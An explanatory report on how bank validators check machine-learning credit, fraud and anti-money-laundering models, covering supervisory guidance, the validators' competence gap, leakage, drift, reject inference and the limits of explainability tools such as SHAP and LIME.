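# Bank model validators and machine learning: the competence gap in credit, fraud and anti-money-laundering models

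## What does a bank model validator do, and what must one know?

In model validation, people who did not build a model check its design, data, performance and use. Banks employ teams of validators to do this for the models that approve loans, flag fraud and identify transfers that may be money laundering. Many of these models now use machine learning, in which an algorithm works out the relation between inputs and outcomes from past data, with little of the formula fixed in advance. Validators do not always have the skills to assess such models well. The competence gap is the difference between the knowledge and skills they have and those they need to find a model's material faults.

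Suppose a bank's consumer lending team has built a model for personal loan applications. It takes about eighty facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debt and missed payments, and estimates the probability that the applicant will default within a year. The developers used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the results of several hundred small decision trees. On past data, the model separates good borrowers from bad ones better than the bank's old scorecard. The lending team wants to start using it next quarter, but it goes to a validator first.

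Supervisors have published guidance on what should happen next. In the United States the standard text for fifteen years was SR 11-7, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is shorter, is not enforceable and excludes generative AI. The OCC's bulletin of the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook booklet on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The British counterpart is SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in force since May 2024 for firms permitted to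 use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

### One credit model on its way to approval

All three documents would count the loan algorithm as a model, since it applies statistical theory to turn input data into estimates. Their definitions differ slightly, as SR 26-2 covers only "complex" methods and SS1/23 also includes qualitative outputs. Because the algorithm counts as a model, the bank enters it in its model inventory, a register of each model's purpose, limits of use, responsible people and validation status. The bank also assigns the model a risk tier, which determines how thoroughly and how often the bank validates it. The Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to base the tier on materiality (roughly, how much money and how many customers depend on the model) and on complexity, which may include how hard the model is to interpret. A boosted-tree model for a large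 loan book would probably rate high on both. The validator has to reassess the tier independently, which is sensible because a team short of time has a reason to understate its model's complexity.

The developers then hand over the model's documentation. Under SS1/23, it should describe the data and any proxies in them, the modelling technique and its mathematics, the tests for tracking performance, and the known limitations. It should be detailed enough for an outsider with the relevant expertise to understand how the model operates and reproduce its results.

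The validator first assesses conceptual soundness, that is, whether the model's design, assumptions and variables make sense for its purpose. Much of this work involves checking data. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024), which draws on more than a decade of managing model risk, lists checks for missing incomes, impossible credit scores and extreme values. A statistical rule can flag an extreme income, but only someone who looks at the context can tell a rich applicant from a typing error. Sudjianto and Zhang also favour variables whose effect runs in one direction, as when a higher income goes with a better score, because a reviewer can then see whether the model makes sense.

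Next the validator varies the inputs. In SR 11-7 the Federal Reserve and OCC explained that a large jump in the output after a small change in an input suggests an unstable model, and that changing several inputs at once can reveal unexpected interactions. In SR 26-2 the agencies now concede that, for some models, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than a review of theoretical construction. They do not mention machine learning at that point, but a boosted-tree model is the obvious case because it has very little theory to review.

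Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the validator compares forecast defaults with real ones over a period that the developers did not use. A model can rank borrowers perfectly and still predict a default rate of 2% where 4% default, so the validator needs to test the ranking and the predicted rate separately. Because loans take time to go bad, SR 11-7 called for early-warning measures alongside the full back-test. The validator may also build an alternative model, called a challenger, for comparison. If the two agree, that is some evidence for the original model, though both may rest on the same bad data.

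Ongoing monitoring continues the checks after launch. The bank looks for changes in its applicants, its products or the economy that take the model outside the conditions it was developed for. It also tracks overrides, the cases in which loan officers set aside the model's answer. If overrides keep improving results, the model probably needs rebuilding. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no interval.

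The validator sets all this out in a report: what the review covered, where the model is weak, and what adjustments or extra controls it needs. For the loan model, the validator might recommend approval for existing customers only, until the developers have tested it on people new to the bank. Under SR 11-7, a bank was not to use a model with significant deficiencies, except under very tight constraints, until they were fixed. It was to reject a model that could not be fixed. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies use softer language, saying that adjustment or redevelopment "may be warranted". Both documents let a bank use a model before validation is complete, with compensating controls. In Britain, validators make a recommendation and a separate approval authority decides, but validators should have access to the board or its committees if they need to escalate a concern.

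Three groups divide this work. Developers build, test and document the model for the business unit that owns it and answers for its use. Validators, who should have no stake in the approval, review the developers' work. Developers may run some of the validation tests themselves if an independent party examines the results and does further work. Internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works, but do not validate the model again. They check whether the inventory is complete, whether validations happen on time, and whether the validators have the competence and standing to find faults and report them. Auditors need modelling knowledge to judge the validators, and a bank with too little of it among its validators cannot assume that its auditors have it.

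### Effective challenge and the condition of expertise

The purpose of the procedure is effective challenge. SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and OCC, defined this as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and produce appropriate changes, and said it depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, defines it as critical analysis by "objective experts" who evaluate model risk and bring about changes throughout the model's life. These experts need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organizational standing to get a model changed. The wording has changed more than the substance. SR 26-2 refers to expertise instead of competence, and to independence instead of incentives, which in 2011 included pay and corporate culture as well as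 separation from the developers.

A bank's management can give validators independence and standing by changing their reporting line and pay and granting them written authority to stop a launch. Expertise takes longer to build, and without it the other two conditions lose most of their value. A validator who cannot follow the loan model, however independent on paper, has to ask the developers what it does and whether an odd result matters. SR 11-7 warned against this, stating that developers are an important source of information but that a bank cannot treat them as objective or rely on them alone. Business users cannot supply the missing challenge either, because, as the two agencies observed in 2011, they are less likely to question an outcome that favours them.

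SR 26-2 arguably puts more weight on knowledge than its predecessor did, since the agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organizational structure. SR 11-7 and SS1/23 both call for technical expertise and familiarity with the line of business, and SS1/23 has banks document the skills each role requires. None of the three sets an examination or a minimum qualification, so how much knowledge is enough remains open. Sudjianto and Zhang describe validation as a mixture of statistics, business, computer science and regulatory compliance. A validator of the loan model would need to know how the bank records a default, be able to read the code, and understand how boosted trees go wrong.

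### The machine learning methods in use

The best available count of model types comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of 118 firms. Gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported AI use cases and transformer-based models 10%, with random forests and decision trees next. The count is a rough guide to what a credit or fraud validator sees, because only 68 of the respondents were banks or building societies and the use cases range from IT operations to insurance.

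A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant's debt is above 40% of income or whether they missed a payment in the past year. Each path ends in a "leaf", where the prediction is the default rate among past borrowers who reached that leaf. One small tree is easy to read but not very accurate. A random forest consists of many trees, each built on a random sample of past cases, with each question chosen from a random subset of the variables. The model averages the trees' predictions, so their individual errors partly cancel out.

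Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. The algorithm fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones have left, and adds a fraction of the result to a running score. After *m* trees the score of an applicant *x* is

F_m(x) = F_(m−1)(x) + η · h_m(x)

where h_m is the newest tree and η, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.1. A loan model then converts the final score F into a probability of default, usually as 1 / (1 + e^(−F)). The developers choose the learning rate, the number of trees and their depth. With too many trees the model begins to fit accidents in the old data that will not recur, a fault known as overfitting, and a validator has to know which of these settings to question. Sudjianto and Zhang note that one can rewrite a boosted-tree model as a linear model with a term for every leaf. That helps in principle, but 300 trees with eight leaves each already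 make 2,400 terms.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, of which there may be thousands or many millions, until the error on past cases is small. The middle layers end up holding mixtures of the original inputs that may not correspond to any concept bankers use. Some networks are designed to produce such mixtures. An autoencoder, for example, can compress hundreds of details of a customer's purchases into a few numbers for another model to use. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are built for text and other sequences and calculate how much each element bears on the others.

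### Four shortfalls that look alike

A validation can fail for want of knowledge, people, access or power, and from outside it is often hard to tell which.

A validator who lacks the necessary knowledge has a competence gap. Suppose that one of the loan model's eighty inputs is the number of calls from the bank's collections desk. Staff make those calls only after a borrower has fallen behind, so the variable largely reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict. The model is very accurate on past loans but will do badly on new applicants, who have had no calls. A validator may have the full file, three months and the authority to stop the launch, and still pass the model because nobody taught them to be suspicious of such good results.

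A capacity shortfall means too few people. Even if four validators are all skilled enough to catch the collections variable, they cannot review ninety models a year that carefully, so reviews run late or shrink to a checklist.

Validators lack access mostly when a model comes from a vendor. If the bank had bought the loan model, the seller might refuse to show the code or the development data. SR 11-7 instructed banks in that position to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepted in *PS6/23* (2023), the policy statement published with SS1/23, that vendors have no obligation to disclose proprietary information. The problem is widespread. In the 2024 British survey, third parties supplied a third of all AI use cases and 64% of those in risk and compliance. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*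 (2026) that 24% of firms in the survey's 2026 edition said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances. About 100 firms completed the 2026 survey, and the answers are their own assessments.

A validator lacks authority if they find and report the collections variable but the head of lending launches the model anyway. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested testing for authority by looking for cases in which a validation had changed a model or its use.

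This report is about the competence gap, and it covers the other three shortfalls where they hide that gap or make it worse. Vendor secrecy hides it because validators who never receive the code never have to show that they could have read it. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they use, but the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority attributed this largely to third-party models, so the figure does not measure skill. Overwork makes the gap worse by leaving no time to learn new methods, and hiring more people with the same training produces more reports without catching more faults. The competence gap is also harder for an auditor or supervisor to see than the other shortfalls. Overdue reviews, refused requests for code and overruled findings all leave a record, but a validator who misses a fault for lack of knowledge writes a clean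 report that reads much like the report on a sound model.

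## Why is a machine learning model harder to check than a traditional scorecard?

Banks have built most of their credit scorecards with logistic regression, which gives each of an applicant's characteristics a fixed weight and adds up the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_k x_k

Here p is the probability that the applicant defaults within a year, the x's are inputs such as income or missed payments, and the β's are coefficients that the developers estimate from past loans. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of default.

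A validator can read a finished scorecard line by line. Suppose the coefficient on missed payments in the past year is 0.70. It is positive, as a lender would expect. Since e^0.70 is about 2, each missed payment doubles the odds of default if the other inputs stay the same, which raises an applicant's risk from 5% to just under 10%. If the standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another) is 0.05, the coefficient is fourteen times its standard error, and a ratio above two is usually statistically significant. Suppose also that years at the current address has a coefficient of +0.02 and a standard error of 0.03. The positive sign implies that people who have lived at the same address for longer are riskier, and the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The validator would ask the developers to explain the variable or drop it. For a scorecard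 with fifteen inputs, the validator has sixteen numbers to check, which are the fifteen coefficients and the intercept.

Boosted trees have no such list. Missed payments might appear in 200 of 300 trees, at different thresholds and after different earlier questions, so their effect depends on the applicant's other answers. Each tree can also be large. A model for predicting default in *Explaining Credit Risk Scoring through Feature Contribution Alignment with Expert Risk Analysts* (2021) had 100 trees, each up to ten questions deep and so with up to 1,024 leaves.

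| Validator's question | Logistic-regression scorecard | Several hundred boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Does an input raise or lower risk? | Read the sign of its coefficient | Estimate the direction with an explainability tool, or have the developers force one direction during training |
| By how much? | Read the size of the coefficient | Change the input for many borrowers and compare the results, which will differ |
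| Could the effect be chance? | Apply a significance test | Refit the model on other samples and with other random seeds |
| Does the model make economic sense? | Go through every coefficient | Check the main inputs, compare with a simpler model and look for segments with large errors |
| Can an outsider rebuild it? | Refit it and get the same coefficients | Obtain the same seeds, settings and software versions first |

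Sudjianto and Zhang describe most of the methods in the right-hand column. They warn that explainability tools such as SHAP and LIME are approximations and may not explain the model accurately. The other replacements have no agreed pass mark. *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, a submission to the European Banking Authority about models for calculating capital requirements, notes that banks lack benchmarks for setting thresholds. It adds that parallel computing and security updates to open-source software can make a model hard to rebuild exactly.

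Comparison with a simpler model is the easiest of these tests to interpret, and it sometimes shows that the more complex model is only slightly better. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees and a logistic regression on loans that the US online lender LendingClub made in 2013. They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). On other loans from 2013, the boosted trees scored 0.652 and the logistic regression 0.637. The gap was smaller on loans from 2016, at 0.659 against 0.653.

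Two models with similar results can still behave very differently on inputs outside the range of their data. Jung and Bracke, of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, fitted a linear and a machine learning model of default to data on 6 million UK mortgages. With a few exceptions, the same inputs mattered most in both. When they plotted the interest rate against predicted risk, the linear model gave a straight line and the other an untidy band of points. A validator could extend the line to find the linear model's prediction at a 10% mortgage rate, which lay outside the plotted range, but could not do the same with the band. Boosted trees return the same answer for every value beyond their last threshold, so a model fitted only to rates below 6% predicts the same risk for a loan at 10% as for the same loan at 6%.

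### An input with no single effect

An interaction, in which the effect of one input depends on another, is the hardest thing to read from a large set of trees. In an invented portfolio of 4,000 borrowers, each of the four groups below has 1,000. The input of interest is whether the borrower opened two or more credit accounts in the past year.

| Borrowers | Default rate, no new accounts | Default rate, two or more | Coefficient on new accounts |
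|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 4% | 10% | +0.98 |
| Short credit history | 12% | 6% | −0.76 |
| Everyone | 8% | 8% | 0 |

New accounts raise the risk for borrowers with long histories and lower it for those with short ones. A logistic regression with one coefficient for new accounts and one for length of history estimates the new-accounts coefficient at exactly zero. It predicts 7% for everyone with a long history and 9% for everyone with a short one, which is wrong by three percentage points in all four groups. A validator would see an insignificant coefficient and probably recommend dropping the variable. If the bank had three times as many borrowers with long histories as with short ones, the overall rate would rise from 6% to 9% with new accounts, and the coefficient would turn positive. It would then be roughly right for borrowers with long histories but have the wrong sign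 for those with short ones.

A tree that splits first on length of history and then on new accounts reproduces all four rates. A good scorecard developer could do the same by adding a term for the combination or building two scorecards. But someone has to think of that combination, and the validator then has one extra coefficient to question. With eighty inputs there are 3,160 possible pairs and 82,160 possible triples, and a boosting algorithm with trees three splits deep can use any of them without flagging it.

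A validator who finds the reversal has to decide whether to believe it. It is plausible, because a burst of borrowing may be a sign of trouble in someone with a long credit record, while for a newcomer each new account means that another lender has checked and approved them. But it could equally be an accident of one year's lending, and the validator has to understand borrowers as well as tree-based models to judge which it is.

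### Overfitting and random cross-validation

Both kinds of model can overfit, but boosted trees have much more freedom to do so. The routine check compares accuracy on the development data with accuracy on loans the developers held back, and a large gap indicates overfitting. The check fails if the developers tried two hundred combinations of tree depth, learning rate and number of trees, then kept whichever did best on the held-back loans, because the choice of settings is then fitted to those loans too. A validator needs to know this can happen, and to ask how many settings the developers tried and on which data. *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* recommends three separate samples plus a set of later loans, and a plot of how much predictive power each setting loses on the later loans.

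Overfitting can also go unnoticed when it affects only a small part of the portfolio. The model may have memorised a few hundred very high earners while its overall score remains acceptable. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest comparing development and test errors segment by segment, and testing the model with small random changes to the inputs.

Many developers test models with random cross-validation. They divide past loans at random into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. This gives a fair estimate of future accuracy only if the cases are independent and future cases arise under the same conditions. Bank data often violate both assumptions. If the file holds twelve monthly records per borrower, nearly every borrower appears in both the training and test parts, and a flexible model can score well by matching test records to borrowers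 it was trained on. Loans from the same month are also affected by the same economic conditions. A random split spreads loans from a recession across all five parts, so the test doesn't measure how a model built before the recession would have performed during it.

The validator can ask for a split that keeps each borrower's records together and tests on a later period, but has to know how the developers assembled the file to see the need for it. Published comparisons of methods are not much help. *TabReD* (2024) found that the datasets researchers commonly use under-represent gradual change over time and sometimes contain leaks. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that tuning models on a random split gave about the same average performance as the time-based split it proposes, though the results were considerably less stable. This supports using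 random splits to choose a model's settings, but they don't replace a final test on later loans.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the development data contain information that the bank would not have had when it made the decision. The count of collections-desk calls in the earlier loan model is an obvious case, but other leaking variables look harmless. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark built from public credit-default data, includes a set of US Small Business Administration loans with a column for the term in months. Among loans whose term was a multiple of twelve, 3.6% defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the others. Loans that ran their course have terms in whole years. For the rest, someone probably replaced the original term with the number of months the loan lasted.

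A scorecard would also have been vulnerable to this, since the term alone had an AUC of 0.881. But a single coefficient can only capture the general tendency for short terms to go with default. Trees can split the variable at as many points as necessary, so they can come closer to the multiple-of-twelve rule, which had an AUC of 0.932.

Developers can also introduce a leak while preparing sound data. In target encoding, they replace a category such as the applicant's employer with the average default rate of past borrowers in that category. If they calculate the averages before setting the test loans aside, the model's inputs will include information about the test outcomes. An employer with a single borrower in the file gets a rate of 0% or 100%, which is that borrower's outcome. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) tested this with a category that had no predictive value and found that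 the false gain in accuracy grew as the number of cases per category fell.

Testing on held-back loans does not expose a leak of the first kind, because those loans carry the same contaminated column. Testing on later loans usually does not either, since developers tend to extract them from the same database after the outcomes are known. Automatic screens help with known patterns (*PaMIR* now has one for multiples of six, ten and twelve), but somebody had to notice the first case. A validator needs to know when each field gets its value, which system writes it, and whether staff overwrite it later. It also helps to know what results are realistic. An AUC of 0.93 on LendingClub data should worry anyone used to seeing about 0.65.

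### The applicants a bank turned down

A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. The development data therefore cover only applicants whom an earlier model or loan officer accepted, but the new model has to score everyone who applies. Held-back samples, cross-validation and later loans also cover only accepted applicants, so they cannot show how well the model scores the rest.

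Measuring the damage requires a lender willing to approve people at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a micro-lender that operated in Spain and did this. Of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of the 1,967 applicants it approved at random. Estimates of the models' AUC on the random sample were off by about 0.12 when they were based only on accepted borrowers. That error is close to the full difference in AUC between random guessing and the LendingClub models above. An ordinary bank with safer customers would probably see a smaller error. The experiment was also expensive, because the random sample contained about 1,300 bad loans.

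Kozodoi and colleagues tested a cheaper correction. They used existing risk scores to guess the outcomes of rejected applicants, repeated the guess many times, and evaluated the model on accepted and rejected applicants together. This cut the error in the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. In their simulations, the method worked better than ignoring the rejected applicants, even when the guesses were poor. Retraining the model with the rejected applicants helped much less.

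To judge whether such a correction is sound, a validator must know the bank's past lending policy, including any decisions loan officers based on information missing from the data. For example, if officers had a rule of rejecting anyone with a court judgment for debt, but the data don't record court judgments, the bank can learn little about those applicants from the few who got loans anyway. The need for a correction also depends on the type of model. If past rejections depended only on recorded inputs, a logistic regression in theory needs no correction. A tree-based model, however, has no formula to extend to applicants unlike any the bank has lent to, so it treats them like the most similar borrowers in its training data.

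### Drift and the 2020 pandemic

A model that was sound at launch can become unsound. Data drift is a change in the applicants, for instance when a bank starts to lend through a price-comparison website. Concept drift is a change in the relation between applicants' characteristics and default. The pandemic caused both. Unemployment rose, but lenders also let mortgage borrowers defer payments, so a lost job no longer led to a recorded default as it had before.

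In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how Covid had affected their machine learning models. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reported that around 35% had seen a negative effect on performance. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) gives the sample as 26 banks, with about 88% of UK bank assets, so 35% is about nine banks. The survey did not measure how far performance fell or what it cost. Bholat and colleagues noted that traditional models also needed recalibrating, so the survey does not show that machine learning fared worse than older methods.

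*PDx* (2025), a study of digital lending, found that every type of model it tested, including logistic regression, deteriorated in use if it wasn't updated. Frequent refitting may give machine learning an advantage in a crisis. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) found that models refitted on rolling six-month windows predicted Chinese bond spreads better than a traditional rating model did from 2020 to 2022. Lenders have to wait longer for the outcomes they need to refit their models, because bond prices are available every day but loans take months to go bad.

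The routine monitoring statistic for a credit model measures only how well it ranks borrowers by risk, so it can miss drift in the default rate. In the LendingClub data, the default rate was 15.6% for loans made in 2013 and 23.3% for those made in 2016. Shoeibi and colleagues found that models trained on the earlier loans ranked the later ones as well as before, but their predicted probabilities were off by seven or eight percentage points on average. A bank that used those probabilities to set interest rates would have charged too little. The error was about as large for logistic regression as for boosted trees. Shifting all the predictions by a constant amount removed most of it, but the researchers could not identify the cause. The dataset omits loans that were still running, which may have inflated the later default rate. When the researchers added artificial drift to check their tests,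 the tests clearly detected only the largest amount, and only in the random forests.

A fall in the ranking statistic is not easy to interpret either. Wang (2026), a validator at Citigroup, writes in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* that diagnosis is often ad hoc and depends on individual judgement. Wang proposes that validators ask, in order, whether the fall could be due to chance, whether the bank has changed its mix of products, and whether applicants within each product have become harder to tell apart. They would attribute to the model only the part of the fall that these do not explain. Wang has tried the procedure only on simulated data, but it shows how much a validator must know about the business before blaming the algorithm. Validators also have reason to ask which years the developers left out. *The Challenger* (2025) excluded 2012, 2013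 and 2018–2020 from its LendingClub data because defaults were unusually low or unstable. That may be acceptable in a research paper, but in a bank it would remove the periods that test a model for drift.

Refitting, the usual remedy for drift, makes more work for validators. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, trained a boosted-tree model on LendingClub loans from before 2010 and did not refit it. Its AUC averaged 0.608 over the next nine years, compared with 0.661 for a model refitted every year. Part of the gap may be due to the first model's short training history, which began only in June 2007. Refitting once and recalibrating twice in the nine years achieved 0.641. But each refit produces several hundred new trees that the last validation report does not cover. *Response to discussion on machine learning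 for IRB models* settles on a refit about every three years for capital models, partly because regulators have to be involved in material changes.

### Testing from the outside

There is a good case for validators checking whether a model's predictions come true instead of trying to read its trees. Fritz-Morgenthal, Hein and Papenbrock (2022), in *Financial Risk Management and Explainable, Trustworthy, Responsible AI*, argue that the choice of tests should depend on what a model is for, whether it is a scorecard or a neural network. A validator can back-test a model on a later year's loans without knowing what boosting is. That test would have caught the mispriced LendingClub loans. It also guards against scorecards that predict badly even though their coefficients look sensible.

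Some machine learning models are also simple enough to read. If each tree splits the data only once, the model reduces to one curve per input, and a validator can look at eighty curves in an afternoon. With two splits per tree, the model is a sum of curves and surfaces for pairs of inputs. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend models of this form, with a limit on the number of pairs. A scorecard with two hundred combination terms would be harder to follow. How hard a model is to check depends more on its depth and size than on whether the bank calls the method machine learning.

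Still, a test on later data shows only how well the model ranked and priced the borrowers whom the bank accepted in that period. It cannot show how the model would perform on applicants the bank turned down, or in a recession if the test years were calm. It can also miss a serious fault in how the model handles a small group. Among 200 borrowers with a true default rate of 5%, chance alone can easily produce an observed rate anywhere from 2% to 8%. And the test is slow, because a one-year default rate for loans made over twelve months takes two years to complete.

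A good result on later data does not rule out leakage unless the bank saved the inputs as they stood at the time of each application. The bank can reduce this risk by running the new model silently beside the old scorecard, storing its inputs and predictions, and waiting for the outcomes. But the old scorecard still decides who gets a loan during that time, so the bank gets no repayment data on applicants whom only the new model would have accepted.

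## How far can explainability tools be trusted?

Testing a model on later loans can show whether its predictions are accurate, but not which inputs they depend on. For a boosted-tree model, validators usually get that information from an explainability tool, which estimates how the trained model's inputs affect its outputs.

Validators can use explainability tools to help judge a model's conceptual soundness. A tool can rank the loan model's eighty inputs by importance and show whether each tends to raise or lower the predicted risk. The validator can then compare these results with what lenders know about borrowers. The count of collections-desk calls, which revealed the outcome in the earlier example, would probably rank near the top and lead the validator to question it.

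Validators also check the reasons a bank gives to people it turns down. US law requires a lender to state the principal reasons for refusing credit, and the regulations discourage giving more than four (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023). The official commentary, quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), requires the reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored". In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders to validate their methods for finding these reasons. It withdrew its circulars on the subject in 2025, but the legal duty remains.

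The tools also help validators look for proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected trait such as sex or race. A bank can leave sex out of a model and still score women differently if other inputs reveal it. Cickovic and Serafino's *Explainability in machine learning* gives the example of the Apple Card, which in 2019 appeared to give women lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. In such a case, a validator uses the tools to look for the inputs that contribute most to the gap between the groups.

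### How four common tools work

The invented portfolio from the previous section has four equal groups of borrowers. New accounts raise the default rate from 4% to 10% for borrowers with long credit histories and lower it from 12% to 6% for those with short ones. Suppose a validator wants to know how a tree model that predicts all four rates correctly uses new accounts.

SHAP explains one prediction at a time. Take a borrower with a long history and several new accounts, whose predicted risk of 10% is two percentage points above the average of 8%. SHAP divides those two points between the inputs, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a joint gain among the players of a game:

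φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ_i is the SHAP value of input i, and d is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that average when input i is also known. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the inputs in which only those in S come before i.

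Two inputs can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half. The average prediction is 8% before either input is known. If only the new accounts are known, it stays at 8%, the average of 10% and 6%. If only the long history is known, it is 7%, the average of 4% and 10%. New accounts therefore receive ½ × [(8 − 8) + (10 − 7)] = 1.5 points, and length of history receives ½ × [(7 − 8) + (10 − 8)] = 0.5. Together they account for the two-point difference between this borrower's prediction of 10% and the average of 8%. For a borrower with a short history and several new accounts, the same calculation gives new accounts −1.5 points. A validator who plots the values for many borrowers will see that the effect of new accounts reverses with length of history, which the scorecard's single coefficient could not show.

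To rank inputs for the whole portfolio, the software averages the absolute SHAP values over all borrowers.

A model cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills them in. It usually takes values from a "background" sample of other borrowers and averages the resulting predictions. Most software chooses these values without regard to the inputs it is holding fixed, and so treats the inputs as independent. That does no harm in this portfolio, because new accounts are equally common among borrowers with long and short histories. For a model with d inputs, the exact calculation needs 2^(d−1) subsets for each input, or about 6 × 10²³ when d is 80. General-purpose SHAP software therefore uses a sample of subsets. TreeSHAP, a version for tree models, avoids this sampling by using the structure of the branches.

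LIME fits a simple model around one prediction. It creates altered copies of the applicant, obtains the complex model's prediction for each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the applicant. It then fits, for example, a short linear formula to those predictions. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, gives the rule for choosing the simple model g:

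minimise L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

L is the error of g in imitating the complex model f, with weights π_x that depend on closeness to the applicant x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The result depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance from x. For the borrower with a long history and new accounts, the fitted formula has new accounts adding six percentage points if LIME counts only copies that differ in one respect, but nothing if it counts all four kinds of borrower equally.

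A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one input. The software sets new accounts to "none" for every borrower and averages the predictions, then does the same with "two or more". Both averages are 8%, so the plot is flat. A validator who looked only at this plot would conclude that the model ignores new accounts.

Permutation importance measures how much accuracy the model loses when an input's values are shuffled among the borrowers, which makes the input useless. In this portfolio, shuffling the new-accounts column lowers the AUC from 0.62 to 0.52, which is barely better than guesswork. The validator learns that the model depends heavily on new accounts, but not whether they raise or lower the risk.

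### Two inputs that carry the same information

Inputs in real credit files overlap, as loan size and monthly repayment do. In the extreme case, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal for every borrower. Suppose both average 0 and both are 1 for a particular applicant. One developer fits the risk score 2x₁ and another fits x₁ + x₂. Both models give this applicant a score of 2 and agree on every other borrower in the file, so no back-test can distinguish them.

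When SHAP treats the inputs as independent, its values for a linear model reduce to β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is the coefficient and μ_i the average of the input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call this the interventional version. Conditional SHAP instead fills in missing inputs only with values that are plausible given the known ones. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and each can be inferred from the other, either alone is enough to predict the score of 2. The input that comes first in the ordering gets all the credit and the other gets none, so each receives 1 when averaged over the two orderings.

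| Model | Score | SHAP values, inputs treated as independent | Conditional SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Suppose that x₁ measures past defaults in the applicant's neighbourhood and x₂ the share of its residents who belong to an ethnic minority. The first model's scores rise in step with x₂, even though x₂ is not in the formula. Given the values (2, 0) for this model, a validator might conclude that its scores are unrelated to ethnicity. Given (1, 1), the validator might conclude that the formula contains x₂ and tell the developers to take it out, which would change nothing.

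The developers could drop either input from the second model, refit it and lose no accuracy. A validator who saw its values of (1, 1) might make a different mistake and conclude that each input supplies half the information, so that dropping one would make the predictions worse.

Conditional SHAP gives identical results for the two models, but they are interchangeable only while the two inputs move together. If a later applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model returns a score of 2 and the second a score of 1.

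### The Bank of England simulation and the regulator's warning

Most correlations in bank data are much weaker than this. Cickovic and Serafino tested whether weak correlations matter in an experiment published on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. They created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, so the weights gave the inputs' true order of importance.

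They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They then applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance to all four models and compared each tool's ranking with the true one for the top ten inputs. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. They repeated the whole exercise 500 times.

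Agreement was close to 1 for every tool on every model when the inputs were independent. When the inputs were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and it varied widely from run to run, sometimes turning negative. Inputs among the top three often dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no true weight moved up. A validator has only one dataset and cannot tell whether it resembles a good run or a bad one.

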